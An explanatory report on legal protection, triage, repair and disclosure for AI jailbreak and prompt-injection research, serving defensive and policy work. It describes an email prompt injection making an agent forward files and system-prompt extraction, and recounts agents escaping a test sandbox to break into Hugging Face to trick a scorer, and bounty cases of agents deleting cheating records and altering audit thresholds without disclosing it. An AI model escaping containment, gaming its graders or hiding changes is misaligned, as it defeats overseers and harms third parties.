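HackerOne also sides with researchers on how much discretion a company should have. Its guide says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that it can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in security research. But HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disputes, so a serious one could still end up in court.

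Protection should also apply from the start of the research, not only once someone submits a report. Otherwise, a tester who spends a month attacking a model and finds nothing to report would have no protection.

New programmes on HackerOne get the older safe harbour by default, but each client company has to switch on the AI version itself. Testers can check whether a programme offers it by looking for the badge on the programme's page. Once a company has switched it on, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes it harder for the company to withdraw the protection quietly.

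Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A company could display the badge and still list jailbreaks as out of scope, and a tester would then have to ask which rule applied. HackerOne's description of the commitments doesn't mention account suspensions, so the document provides a legal safe harbour but may not provide a technical one.

Companies have their own reason to adopt such a promise. Some privacy laws that require companies to report data breaches distinguish between authorised and unauthorised access. HackerOne suggests that a clear statement of permission may help a company show that a tester's access to data was not a reportable breach.

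### The copyright ruling of 2024

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests to exempt activities from section 1201 and advises the Librarian of Congress on which to grant. Some security research was already exempt when Jonathan Weiss asked in 2023 for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security testing, supported his request and argued for a broader exemption. The Librarian refused to grant one in October 2024.

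The refusal was only a limited setback for researchers. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, had advised against the exemption mainly because section 1201 probably doesn't forbid the research. The section applies only when someone circumvents a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The Register considered three kinds of measure that researchers had described.

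- **Accounts.** A password does control access. But a banned researcher who opens a new account is using a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These stop users from sending too many requests in a short time. They don't require anyone to supply a key or code, and researchers who slow down their requests are complying with the limit.
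- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training don't require a key either, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them. The system also appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other, so the prompt doesn't disable the safeguard.

The Register added that this was not an approval of the conduct. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may still be breaking a contract.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that comments on these requests, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits, but not about every jailbreak. NTIA argued that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt (hidden instructions that a developer adds to a conversation) from a model trained to keep it secret would circumvent a technical measure.

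The Copyright Office's reading doesn't bind the courts, so a judge could take NTIA's view. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for similar findings, namely answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Testers in that programme have OpenAI's permission, but someone trying the same thing elsewhere would face any remaining legal risk.

The U.S. Copyright Office also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. Supporters of the exemption described a general chilling effect but didn't name a project abandoned because of the law. The Register cited Longpre and colleagues' paper against the exemption, quoting its statement that legal safe harbours don't prevent account suspensions. The Register concluded that an exemption would leave the main obstacle in place because the companies control the accounts. An exemption might also have implied that any research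 it didn't cover was illegal.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that a tester who receives a threat based on section 1201 can now cite the ruling in reply. Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the article, had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, so he had an interest in presenting the result as a partial success. But the article also warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

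The next round is already under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for evidence in favour of new or expanded exemptions, which the Office has grouped into ten classes. Opponents have until 22 February 2027. Anyone who argues for AI research in that proceeding will need better evidence of causation, ideally an example of a specific study that someone dropped because of section 1201.

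### Hacking law and the Justice Department

The copyright ruling doesn't settle how the CFAA applies to jailbreaks. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The same reasoning should help a tester who has a valid account and only types forbidden questions. However, the court did not decide whether a limit that exists only in a contract or policy can restrict authorisation.

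In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer only to test for, investigate or correct security flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. Researchers must also use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

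A prompt injection that leaks someone's email fits this definition easily. A test of whether a chatbot treats job applicants of different races equally fits much less well, because it involves no security breach. Universal jailbreaks fall in between. A tester could argue that safeguards against biological weapons promote safety, but a prosecutor might reply that a model that gives a forbidden answer doesn't have a "security flaw" in the usual sense.

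In late 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne had also asked the department for guidance. In January 2026, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the existing policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, so it complements a company's safe harbour but doesn't replace it.

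### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further than US policy in its treatment of independent evaluators. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give these evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. This amounts to both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

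To qualify for the EU protection, evaluators must not, among other things, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential data or use their findings to make threats. The main limit is that each company selects the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria. Someone who tests a model without applying can't count on the promise. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

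In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authority. As passed, the Act contained no defence for good-faith research, so a tester depends heavily on the owner's consent. A company can give that consent for its own systems by publishing a safe harbour.

### What no company can waive

A company's promise not to sue binds only that company. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, although the company's permission may affect whether the testing was a crime. If the offence is accessing a computer without authorisation, a tester whom the owner invited has a strong defence.

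A developer's permission does not protect testers when the law forbids the material itself. In some countries, it can be a crime to knowingly prompt an image generator for certain images, such as sexual images of children, even to test its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such tests. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a narrow form of this protection, under which it could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether models can produce such images. Without legal authorisation, the safe course is not to run the test, even if a bounty's scope seems to allow it.

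Export controls and sanctions can also stop a company from working with testers it wants to use. While the US government's order on Fable 5 was in force in June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign national test the model. Sanctions can prevent a US company from paying a tester in certain countries.

### A prompt injection that passes through another firm

Third parties cause the most practical difficulty, because an agent is useful largely for what it can do in other companies' services. Suppose a tester wants to show that an email can hijack an OpenAI agent. The tester opens two accounts with an email provider, connects one to the agent through MCP, and sends that account a message containing planted instructions. When the tester asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards a dummy file to the tester's other account. The attack works six times out of ten.

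OpenAI's rules allow the attack on its agent, and the success rate is above OpenAI's 50% minimum. But the email service belongs to someone else, and under OpenAI's rules, MCP testing "must comply with the terms of service of any third parties". If the provider's terms forbid sending malicious content, the tester has broken both the provider's rules and OpenAI's. The provider could close both accounts. OpenAI could refuse to pay, and might argue that its legal safe harbour no longer applied.

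The provider would probably have a weak case under the CFAA, since the tester used valid passwords and saw nobody else's data. The Copyright Office's ruling would also make a claim under section 1201 difficult. Breach of contract would be easier to show, although the provider would probably struggle to prove that a dummy file in two test accounts had cost it much money.

HackerOne's safe harbour wouldn't fully solve the problem even if the agent's maker had adopted it, because it covers only AI systems the maker owns or controls. The maker would have promised to support the tester against the email provider, but HackerOne's announcement doesn't define "support". In Longpre and colleagues' version, the company only has to make it known that the research was in good faith, which could help the tester in court but wouldn't cover their legal fees.

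HackerOne had raised a related problem with the Copyright Office, that a model's owner may take part in a bounty programme while the companies that run the model on their own platforms do not. The Register noted that HackerOne had provided no evidence of this, and did not pursue the point. The problem has become more important since 2024, as companies have connected agents to more outside services.

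The tester could avoid the legal risk by asking the email provider for permission, or by using a private mail server. A private server is quicker to arrange, but OpenAI could reasonably question whether the attack would work on a real user, because a commercial provider's spam filter might have stopped the message.

The risk would be greater if the inbox contained someone else's information. If a colleague had shared a folder with the tester, and the agent forwarded the colleague's file instead of the dummy, OpenAI's rules would require the tester to stop, report the exposure and delete the copy. Following these rules should preserve the tester's protection from OpenAI, but it wouldn't remove the colleague's rights under privacy law. Testers should therefore use fresh accounts that have no access to anyone else's files.

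Even a careful tester can face legal trouble if OpenAI tells the email provider about the test. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a good rule for this in its bug bounty. It may share technical details with an affected third party, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the third party to commit to not taking legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. An AI company could copy this rule. It could also ask the services it connects to its agents to authorise testing, which would help more because testers would have permission before they began.

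### Whether protection would shelter attackers

Companies' main objection to broad protection is that attackers would claim it too. The legal safe harbour addresses this because conduct is judged afterwards, so a criminal who stole data or sold a jailbreak could still be sued. Serious criminals also tend to hide their identity, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters them less than it deters a university researcher who publishes under their own name.

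Promising not to close researchers' accounts is riskier than promising not to sue them. An attacker could register a respectable project on weapons safeguards, keep an account the company would otherwise have closed, and never report the jailbreak that worked. The proposed checks would make this harder, since the attacker would need ties to a recognised institution and have to keep to the registered plan. If a university approved the researchers and had to answer for any misuse, as Longpre and colleagues suggest, it would have good reason to check them carefully.

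A company offering a technical safe harbour can also keep its safeguards on, blocking dangerous answers while leaving a registered tester's account open. An impostor would then gain extra attempts but not a less guarded model. Extra attempts would still help someone looking for a universal jailbreak, so for subjects such as biological weapons, a company would have good reason to limit account protection to vetted testers.

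Longpre and colleagues accept that others may weigh the risks differently, and call for more evidence on the trade-offs. A company could collect some of this evidence by running a trial with registered researchers on less dangerous subjects. It could then publish how many accounts its systems flagged, how many it suspended, and how many of those suspensions an independent reviewer reversed.

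## What happens to a report: sorting, repair and publication

Once a tester sends a report, the company has to check that the flaw is real, repair it if it can, and agree with the tester on what to publish. AI complicates every stage. Language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, and a jailbreak rarely has a complete fix, so it may still work if the tester publishes it on a fixed date.

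### How companies sort reports

Google's own security engineers triage the reports, rating each for its quality and for the severity and impact of the flaw. Most reports go no further, according to Wang and colleagues' study of the company's bounty. Others reveal several problems, and the engineers pass each one to the team responsible for the product.

Google treats two flaws as duplicates if they have the same underlying cause, such as one piece of faulty code that makes two web pages expose customer records.

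Jailbreaks have no code to compare, so a company could use the repair itself to test for duplicates. It would train a classifier on the first jailbreak, try the second, and count them as duplicates if the classifier blocks both. But the result depends on how thorough the repair is. A very broad repair could turn dozens of independent discoveries into duplicates, and testers would lose money as a result. It would be fairer to pay for any new method that works when it is submitted, although the company might then pay several times for one weakness.

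Triagers also need to know exactly what the tester was using, because a triager who tries the prompt on the wrong version may see a refusal and close a valid report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester reached it and, because laws differ between countries, where the tester is. People can use Claude, for example, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product, with or without extended reasoning. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

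### The flood of machine-written reports

A language model can produce a report within seconds, with the right headings, a plausible explanation and code that looks like proof. A human triager may then need hours to establish that the reported flaw doesn't exist. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a 334% rise in the volume of Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks.

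Suppose a small software project gets ten reports a month, two of them valid, and spends three hours checking each. It spends 15 hours for every real flaw. If worthless reports raise the monthly total to 40, checking takes 120 hours, about three-quarters of a full-time job, and the project still finds only two flaws, at 60 hours each.

The best-known bounty programme to close because of AI-generated reports is that of curl, a free program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over the internet. The project ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of such reports. Without a reward, nobody has a financial reason to send in guesses. But curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had written months earlier that even a smaller reward would make the work less attractive to some professional and highly skilled researchers.

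OpenAI instead raised its rewards in November 2026 and added a bonus for good reports. It can afford a triage team, which a small open-source project usually can't, so curl's decision to close its bounty doesn't show that AI laboratories should do the same.

AI tools find many real flaws, so banning AI-written reports would also be a mistake. Most platforms and projects have instead adopted rules that make it harder to send a careless report, and Oyama and colleagues have collected examples.

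| Platform or project | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Testers must include a working demonstration and keep strictly to the scope |
| Immunefi | Newcomers may send one report every 24 hours until they earn their first reward |
| Cantina | Testers pay a deposit, which the platform keeps if the report is spam or low-effort AI work |
| Code4rena | Testers with a poor record may send fewer reports |
| Bugcrowd | Anyone who sends low-effort reports in bulk faces a permanent ban |
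| Node.js, on HackerOne | Newcomers without a reputation score can't send reports |

Cantina refunds a tester's deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith. This protects honest testers only if the triager can tell an honest mistake from a lazy one. A newcomer whose first discovery is serious has to report it to Node.js by some route other than HackerOne.

Demands for proof can also lead triagers to reject good reports. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, secret codes that give access to a system. According to Oyama and colleagues, triagers closed some of these reports as "informative" because they wanted proof that an attacker could use the keys, which GitGuardian could have provided only by carrying out an attack. Anyone who has to prove that a jailbreak is universal could have the same problem.

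### What entry costs do to a company's profit

Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether such rules help the companies that receive the reports. They treat every rule as a burden on testers who take part, whether it takes their money, time or privacy. In the model, expert researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw first earns a bounty and some reputation, while an attacker who finds it first profits from a break-in.

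Researchers keep joining until the expected payoff for one more of them only just covers the entry cost:

expected payoff with *n* researchers = entry cost

Each researcher's payoff falls as more join, because they share the same prizes, so a higher entry cost reduces the number who join. It doesn't change the number of attackers, because they never use the platform.

The company's costs have three parts:

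total cost = damage from attacks + bounties paid + *β* × total search effort

Here *β* is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of searching produces. Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports rises in proportion to total effort, and that the company leaves its bounty unchanged when the platform changes its rules.

A higher entry cost then reduces the company's spending on bounties and on checking reports, but attackers face less competition and find more flaws first. In the main example, the number of expert researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

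| Processing cost (*β*) | Total cost before the rule | Total cost after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |
| 0.2 | 14.950 | 15.013 | +0.062 |
| 0.4 | 16.801 | 15.748 | −1.053 |
| 0.8 | 20.502 | 17.218 | −3.283 |

The table shows that the rule makes the company 1.177 units worse off when reports cost nothing to process. The other rows imply that the rule cuts total search effort from about 9.25 units to 3.68, which saves the company 5.57 × *β* on processing. The company therefore breaks even when *β* is about 0.211 and gains from the rule when *β* is higher.

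Companies that would suffer most from a break-in also lose most from the rule. When the damage from one attack falls from 30 units to 10, the loss at zero processing cost shrinks from 1.18 to 0.51 and the break-even point drops to 0.118. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty after the rule change never gains from the rule, because it could already reduce the number of researchers by paying less.

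The model can't show whether deposits improve the quality of reports, because it contains no bad reports. Everyone who leaves in it is a capable researcher, but the rules exist mainly to deter people who send junk. If a deposit kept out spam but few experts, a company would do much better than the table suggests. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a filter aimed at worthless reports would be better than a general barrier, provided it rarely rejected genuine ones.

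The exact threshold also depends on numbers that the team assumed rather than measured. They made break-ins so profitable that attackers win most races. With less successful attackers, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the rule would help more companies. Losing researchers would also matter less if attackers mostly look for different flaws from researchers, as some of the research the team cites suggests.

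For jailbreaks, the model errs in the other direction. It assumes that a company discovers and patches any flaw an attacker exploits, but the company may not notice someone quietly using a jailbreak. An AI laboratory could therefore lose more from each researcher who stays away than the model implies.

The paper also contains a test that a company can apply to its own records. A new rule has definitely helped if

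money saved > damage from one attack × valid severe reports lost

Suppose a rule saves a company $40,000 a month and it receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws. If one attack would cost $15,000, the rule has paid for itself, because the extra damage can't exceed $30,000. If one attack would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might not have found either flaw. The platform's statistics could be misleading, because in the main example each remaining researcher's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.69% to 2.30% after the rule, even though researchers as a group find fewer flaws.

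### Why a jailbreak is hard to repair

Engineers repair ordinary software by finding and changing the faulty code, and they usually add an automatic test that repeats the attack on every later version. A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak has to change the model's behaviour, put a filter around the model, or limit what the product can do.

To retrain the model, the developer generates many variations of the reported prompt and trains the model to refuse them. Developers also use AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to find more attacks for this training. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher quoted in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and no list is exhaustive. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that researchers have kept finding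 new loopholes since late 2022 as companies closed the old ones.

Cui's comparison with a list is a little too pessimistic. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of reported attacks, the classifier also stopped attacks that weren't on the list. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's more optimistic view of repair. But the improvement applies to attacks that resemble known ones. According to CNAS (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February 2026.

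Adding a classifier is often quicker than retraining the model, because the model itself doesn't have to change. The main drawback is that a classifier can block far more harmless requests than attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of every 10 million requests use a certain jailbreak. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else will stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. The developer can make the classifier less sensitive, but then more attacks will succeed.

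A fix has the worst side effects when attackers and honest users make nearly identical requests, as programmers found when Anthropic blocked the Fable 5 bypass.

A repair can also disappear when the developer releases its next model. Developers train new models on different data and sometimes in different ways, so the new model may not learn a refusal that the old one had. Separate classifiers are easier to keep, but some need changes to work with a new model. For instance, the probe in Anthropic's newest design relies on internal numbers that mean something different in each model. The developer therefore has to keep a library of old attacks and run each one several times against every new release.

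### A "resolved" jailbreak that still worked

One researcher's experience suggests that developers may not always do this. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found seven jailbreaks that got various chatbots to give dangerous information. Two worked on Claude. The researcher told Anthropic, which marked both as "resolved".

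A few days before Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, the researcher tried one of them again, and Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher says Anthropic didn't answer emails about it.

The jailbreak, known as Inception, had probably been public since April 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon team that helps people report flaws to the companies responsible, published a notice about a jailbreak of that name. The notice listed Claude among the affected products. The name and the university connection suggest that the two are the same, in which case the method still worked 19 months after the public warning.

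This is one person's account, and it has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have fixed an older model and lost the fix in a later one. The first fix may have lowered the success rate but not to zero, so that a few more attempts succeeded. Or Anthropic may have judged the answers too harmless to justify a filter that would annoy honest users. The CERT Coordination Center had rated the jailbreak, taken alone, as low severity.

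None of these explanations justifies the label "resolved", which on HackerOne means that nobody can reproduce the flaw any more. The bug can't be excused on the grounds that models are hard to repair either, because the hard part is stopping new wordings, and these prompts were unchanged. Blocking the exact text would have done little against a determined attacker, but the company could easily have checked whether the same prompts still worked.

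A more useful label would include the model version, the date, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. For example, a company could write that a jailbreak worked in 40 of 100 attempts before the repair and in 2 of 100 afterwards. Testers could check these figures, and the company could reopen the report automatically if the rate rose in a new model.

Flaws other than jailbreaks can also be slow to fix. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP, the standard that connects AI agents to other services. Anthropic introduced the standard, but other organisations also write software that uses it, and the researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately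 were still unfixed.

That pattern is weak evidence for early publication. Publicity may make companies work faster, but the pattern would look the same if Alt Security had waited for each fix before publishing. It does show that a private report doesn't guarantee a patch, even when the flaw is in ordinary code and can be patched.

### Disclosure deadlines and AI

Coordinated disclosure is meant to limit such delays. The finder publishes at a set deadline whether or not the company has finished the patch, so the company can't ignore the report indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies the usual 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days. Finders often shorten the wait if attackers are already using the flaw.

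A short delay is fairly safe for ordinary software, because two people seldom find the same flaw at about the same time. Oyama and colleagues cite figures from RAND, an American research institute, which put the chance of a second discovery at under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. A company that leaves a flaw open for years therefore takes a much bigger risk.

These figures may not apply to jailbreaks. Anyone with an account can look for one, and people copy and adapt each other's prompts, so independent discovery is probably more common. If so, secrecy protects the public for a shorter time.

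It is also less clear what should happen at the deadline. After 90 days, a developer may have blocked the reported prompt but not every variation. Publishing a full description would then help attackers find the variations that still work. But if the finder waits for a complete repair, the public may never learn of the flaw.

The Inception case also shows that companies affected by the same flaw can get different amounts of time to respond before publication. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The team published on 25 April 2025, after notifying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March (50 days earlier), Meta on 18 March (38 days) and X, the maker of Grok, on 8 April (17 days).

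When several companies' products share a flaw, a single publication date is hard to avoid, because describing the flaw in one product would expose the others. But companies fix flaws at different speeds. The finder can wait for the slowest company, which leaves users of every product uninformed in the meantime, or publish once the first has a fix and expose users of the rest.

The notice states that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. It includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the method a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture and promised to keep improving its safeguards. It lists the other six companies' status as "unknown", so readers could not tell which products were safe to use. The team limited the help it gave attackers by describing both methods only in general terms and leaving out the prompts.

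Confidentiality agreements make it harder for companies to coordinate. A tester in a private programme who finds that a jailbreak for one company's model also works on a rival's may not be free to warn the rival, and the company that ran the bounty is unlikely to do so itself.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many companies

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that a tester can notify everyone affected with a single form. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots. The process would go like this:

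1. The tester answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the site directs the tester to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal.
2. The site then shows only the questions that fit the case. Six answers are compulsory, and a tester who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields.
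3. The tester selects the affected products. The site brings up policies that the flaw may violate and suggests recipients, such as the three developers, the CERT Coordination Center and a public database of AI incidents.
4. The site produces a report in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The tester can download it and handle the rest alone.
5. If the tester prefers, the site sends the report to the chosen recipients, either directly into their systems or to their official email addresses.

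Each company would still do its own triage and repair, but all three would hear of the flaw on the same day. This would avoid the unequal notice periods of the Inception case.

The team tested early versions of the form with security researchers between June and August 2025. The researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found, and described the problems they had with it. Some terms were unclear, some questions had no "unknown" option, and the researchers wanted space to explain the files they uploaded. The team corrected these problems.

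These sessions are reasonable evidence that experienced researchers can use the form. They don't show whether the form would lead people to report more flaws or help companies sort and repair them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions for later research. Several organisations had promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but a company that receives a report doesn't have to act on it.

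The design also makes reporting easier at a time when companies are struggling with too many reports. Someone could use an AI model to fill in the form and send the same worthless report to dozens of organisations at once. The team recognises that people could abuse the system without proper access controls. But FLARE-AI doesn't require testers to identify themselves, so it can't easily use the reputation scores or deposits that bounty platforms rely on. A coordinator could check each report before forwarding it to the other organisations, but this would add a delay and require staff.

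FLARE-AI doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality agreements either, because a tester bound by one could break it by selecting a second recipient. Companies would have to change their agreements to allow confidential reports to other affected developers. They would lose little by doing so, since the details would stay out of public view.

A shared report also does not settle when to publish. People who receive flaw reports told the team that they need to know whether the finder has already gone public or is about to. Of the 12 existing reporting systems in the survey, only those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center included this question.

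### When to publish, wait or keep a flaw secret

Publication is most valuable when people outside the company can act on the information. Users can turn off a risky feature, rival developers can test their own models, and other researchers can check whether a repair works. Publication also makes it harder for a company to close a report and forget it. These benefits are greatest for reports of biased behaviour. An employer that uses a model to sort job applications needs to know if it treats some groups worse, and a description of the bias gives attackers almost nothing. The finder might give the company a week or two to check the facts, but has little reason to wait for a complete repair.

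Delaying publication works best when a patch is likely and the flaw is hard to find. An error that exposes customers' conversations fits both conditions, so the usual 90 days makes sense. For hijacked agents, the case for delay depends on the cause. If it is a badly designed connection to an email service, engineers can change the code and publish the details afterwards. If it is the model's tendency to obey planted text, a company may only be able to make the attack less reliable. The finder could then publish a warning and advice for users, but leave out the text that makes the attack work.

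The case for secrecy is strongest when a report could help someone cause irreversible harm and no reliable repair exists. A universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons is one example, and most readers could do nothing to protect themselves from it. The company could still disclose that the jailbreak existed, which models it affected and how well any repair worked.

| Flaw | Who should know first | What to publish, and when |
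|---|---|---|
| Leak of customers' data | The product's maker | Full details after a patch, or after about 90 days |
| Hijacked agent | The makers of the agent and the connected service | A warning to users by the deadline, with the working text held back while it still succeeds |
| Jailbreak with low-risk answers | All affected developers | The method, after a short delay |
| Universal jailbreak on biological weapons | All affected developers and a government testing body, in confidence | The affected models and the result of the repair, but not the method |
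| Biased behaviour | The developer, for a short time to respond | The full results and the test data, where privacy allows |

Whether a jailbreak counts as low-risk or dangerous depends on how people grade its severity, and the company has an interest in the grade. It could call a minor jailbreak dangerous to avoid embarrassment, or a serious one minor to avoid the cost of repairing it. If a government testing body also received the report, it could challenge the company's decision and try the same prompts on later models. The CERT Coordination Center, which already receives reports on many companies' products, could publish a short notice whenever an old jailbreak starts working again.

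## Failures that bounties do not reach

A company can triage and repair only the flaws that someone reports, and an outside tester with an account sees only what a released product does in their own sessions. Such testing can find a jailbreak, a hijacked agent or a leak of customers' data, but it reveals much less about failures inside the company before a release, models that pursue a task in ways nobody asked for, harms that appear only across many users, and slow social harms such as bias. Organisers have tried bounties for misbehaving agents and for bias, with mixed results.

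### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype used only internally. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on the two models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, none of which OpenAI had intended.

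Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, using AI models to find suspicious activity in its security records. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

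OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The two groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents went on to join the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

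OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May, before the Hugging Face breach, and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

No existing AI bounty could have caught this. The prototype that did most of the damage had no public version, so testers could not try it. Testers with access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a more limited system, because OpenAI let some agents in its tests reason for far longer than customers can. OpenAI also says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a tester who tried to reproduce it would probably have seen the safeguards work.

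Ordinary security bounties might have led to fixes for some of the software flaws that the agents exploited. One was a previously unknown flaw in a product that OpenAI used internally, which an outside researcher could have reported to the product's maker. Fixing it would have made the escape harder, but the models would still have been inclined to cheat and OpenAI's monitoring would still have been weak.

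*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for this kind of gap, in which a good result for a company's most visible model or system may hide a riskier one elsewhere. Anthropic had a similar gap when its standing bounty tested a copy of the model with the biological weapons filters on, while the filters were off on its contractors' platforms.

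Employees can see such failures, so one option is to pay them to report dangerous practices. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, briefly mentions this idea, with the example of a laboratory that builds highly autonomous systems "without proper regard for safety". That description is too vague to serve as a rule for payment. An outside organisation offering the money also couldn't reproduce what the employee described, and only the laboratory could fix it.

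### Bounties for misbehaving agents

OpenAI first treated the July incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Other companies' agents have done similar things on a smaller scale. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

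Outsiders can find some of this behaviour in released models. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, paid for examples between 5 August and 9 September 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. It paid $1,000 for one, $500 each for three and $250 each for five, a total of $3,750.

Each entrant supplied a prompt, a description and a self-contained copy of the computer environment. Palisade's staff ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, used a language model to search the logs for misbehaviour, and then reviewed every example themselves.

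In the winning entry, an agent had to solve a puzzle by hand, without writing a program, but it wrote one anyway. When the puzzle's software detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file. In another entry, an agent had to audit some transactions and pass an automatic check that required it to find several anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000 and edited the total in the report by hand. It later repaired a real fault in the audit software but never restored the threshold or mentioned the change when questioned.

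Palisade met the requirement for a reproducible result fairly well, because its staff could run every entry in the same environment. Its rule for success was less clear. The eight criteria included "viral potential", and entrants could keep adjusting a prompt until an agent misbehaved. In one winning entry, the instructions threatened the agent with punishment and a scripted character urged it to escape. Palisade didn't test variations of the prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour would have occurred without such pressure. Palisade also couldn't retrain the models, so any repair was up to their developers.

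*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that laboratories themselves pay for such findings. It proposes rewarding almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, unless the user was clearly at fault. These flaws include dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks, agents that harm their users, and harmful scheming, such as a model trying to blackmail someone. A laboratory running the programme could at least try to fix what testers found.

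"Substantial harm" is a vague standard, and triagers would disagree about how to apply it. The essay's best remedy is for companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons for each decision, so that testers can learn the standard from past cases. Scheming would still be hard to judge, because a tester can see what a model did but may not see the reasoning behind it.

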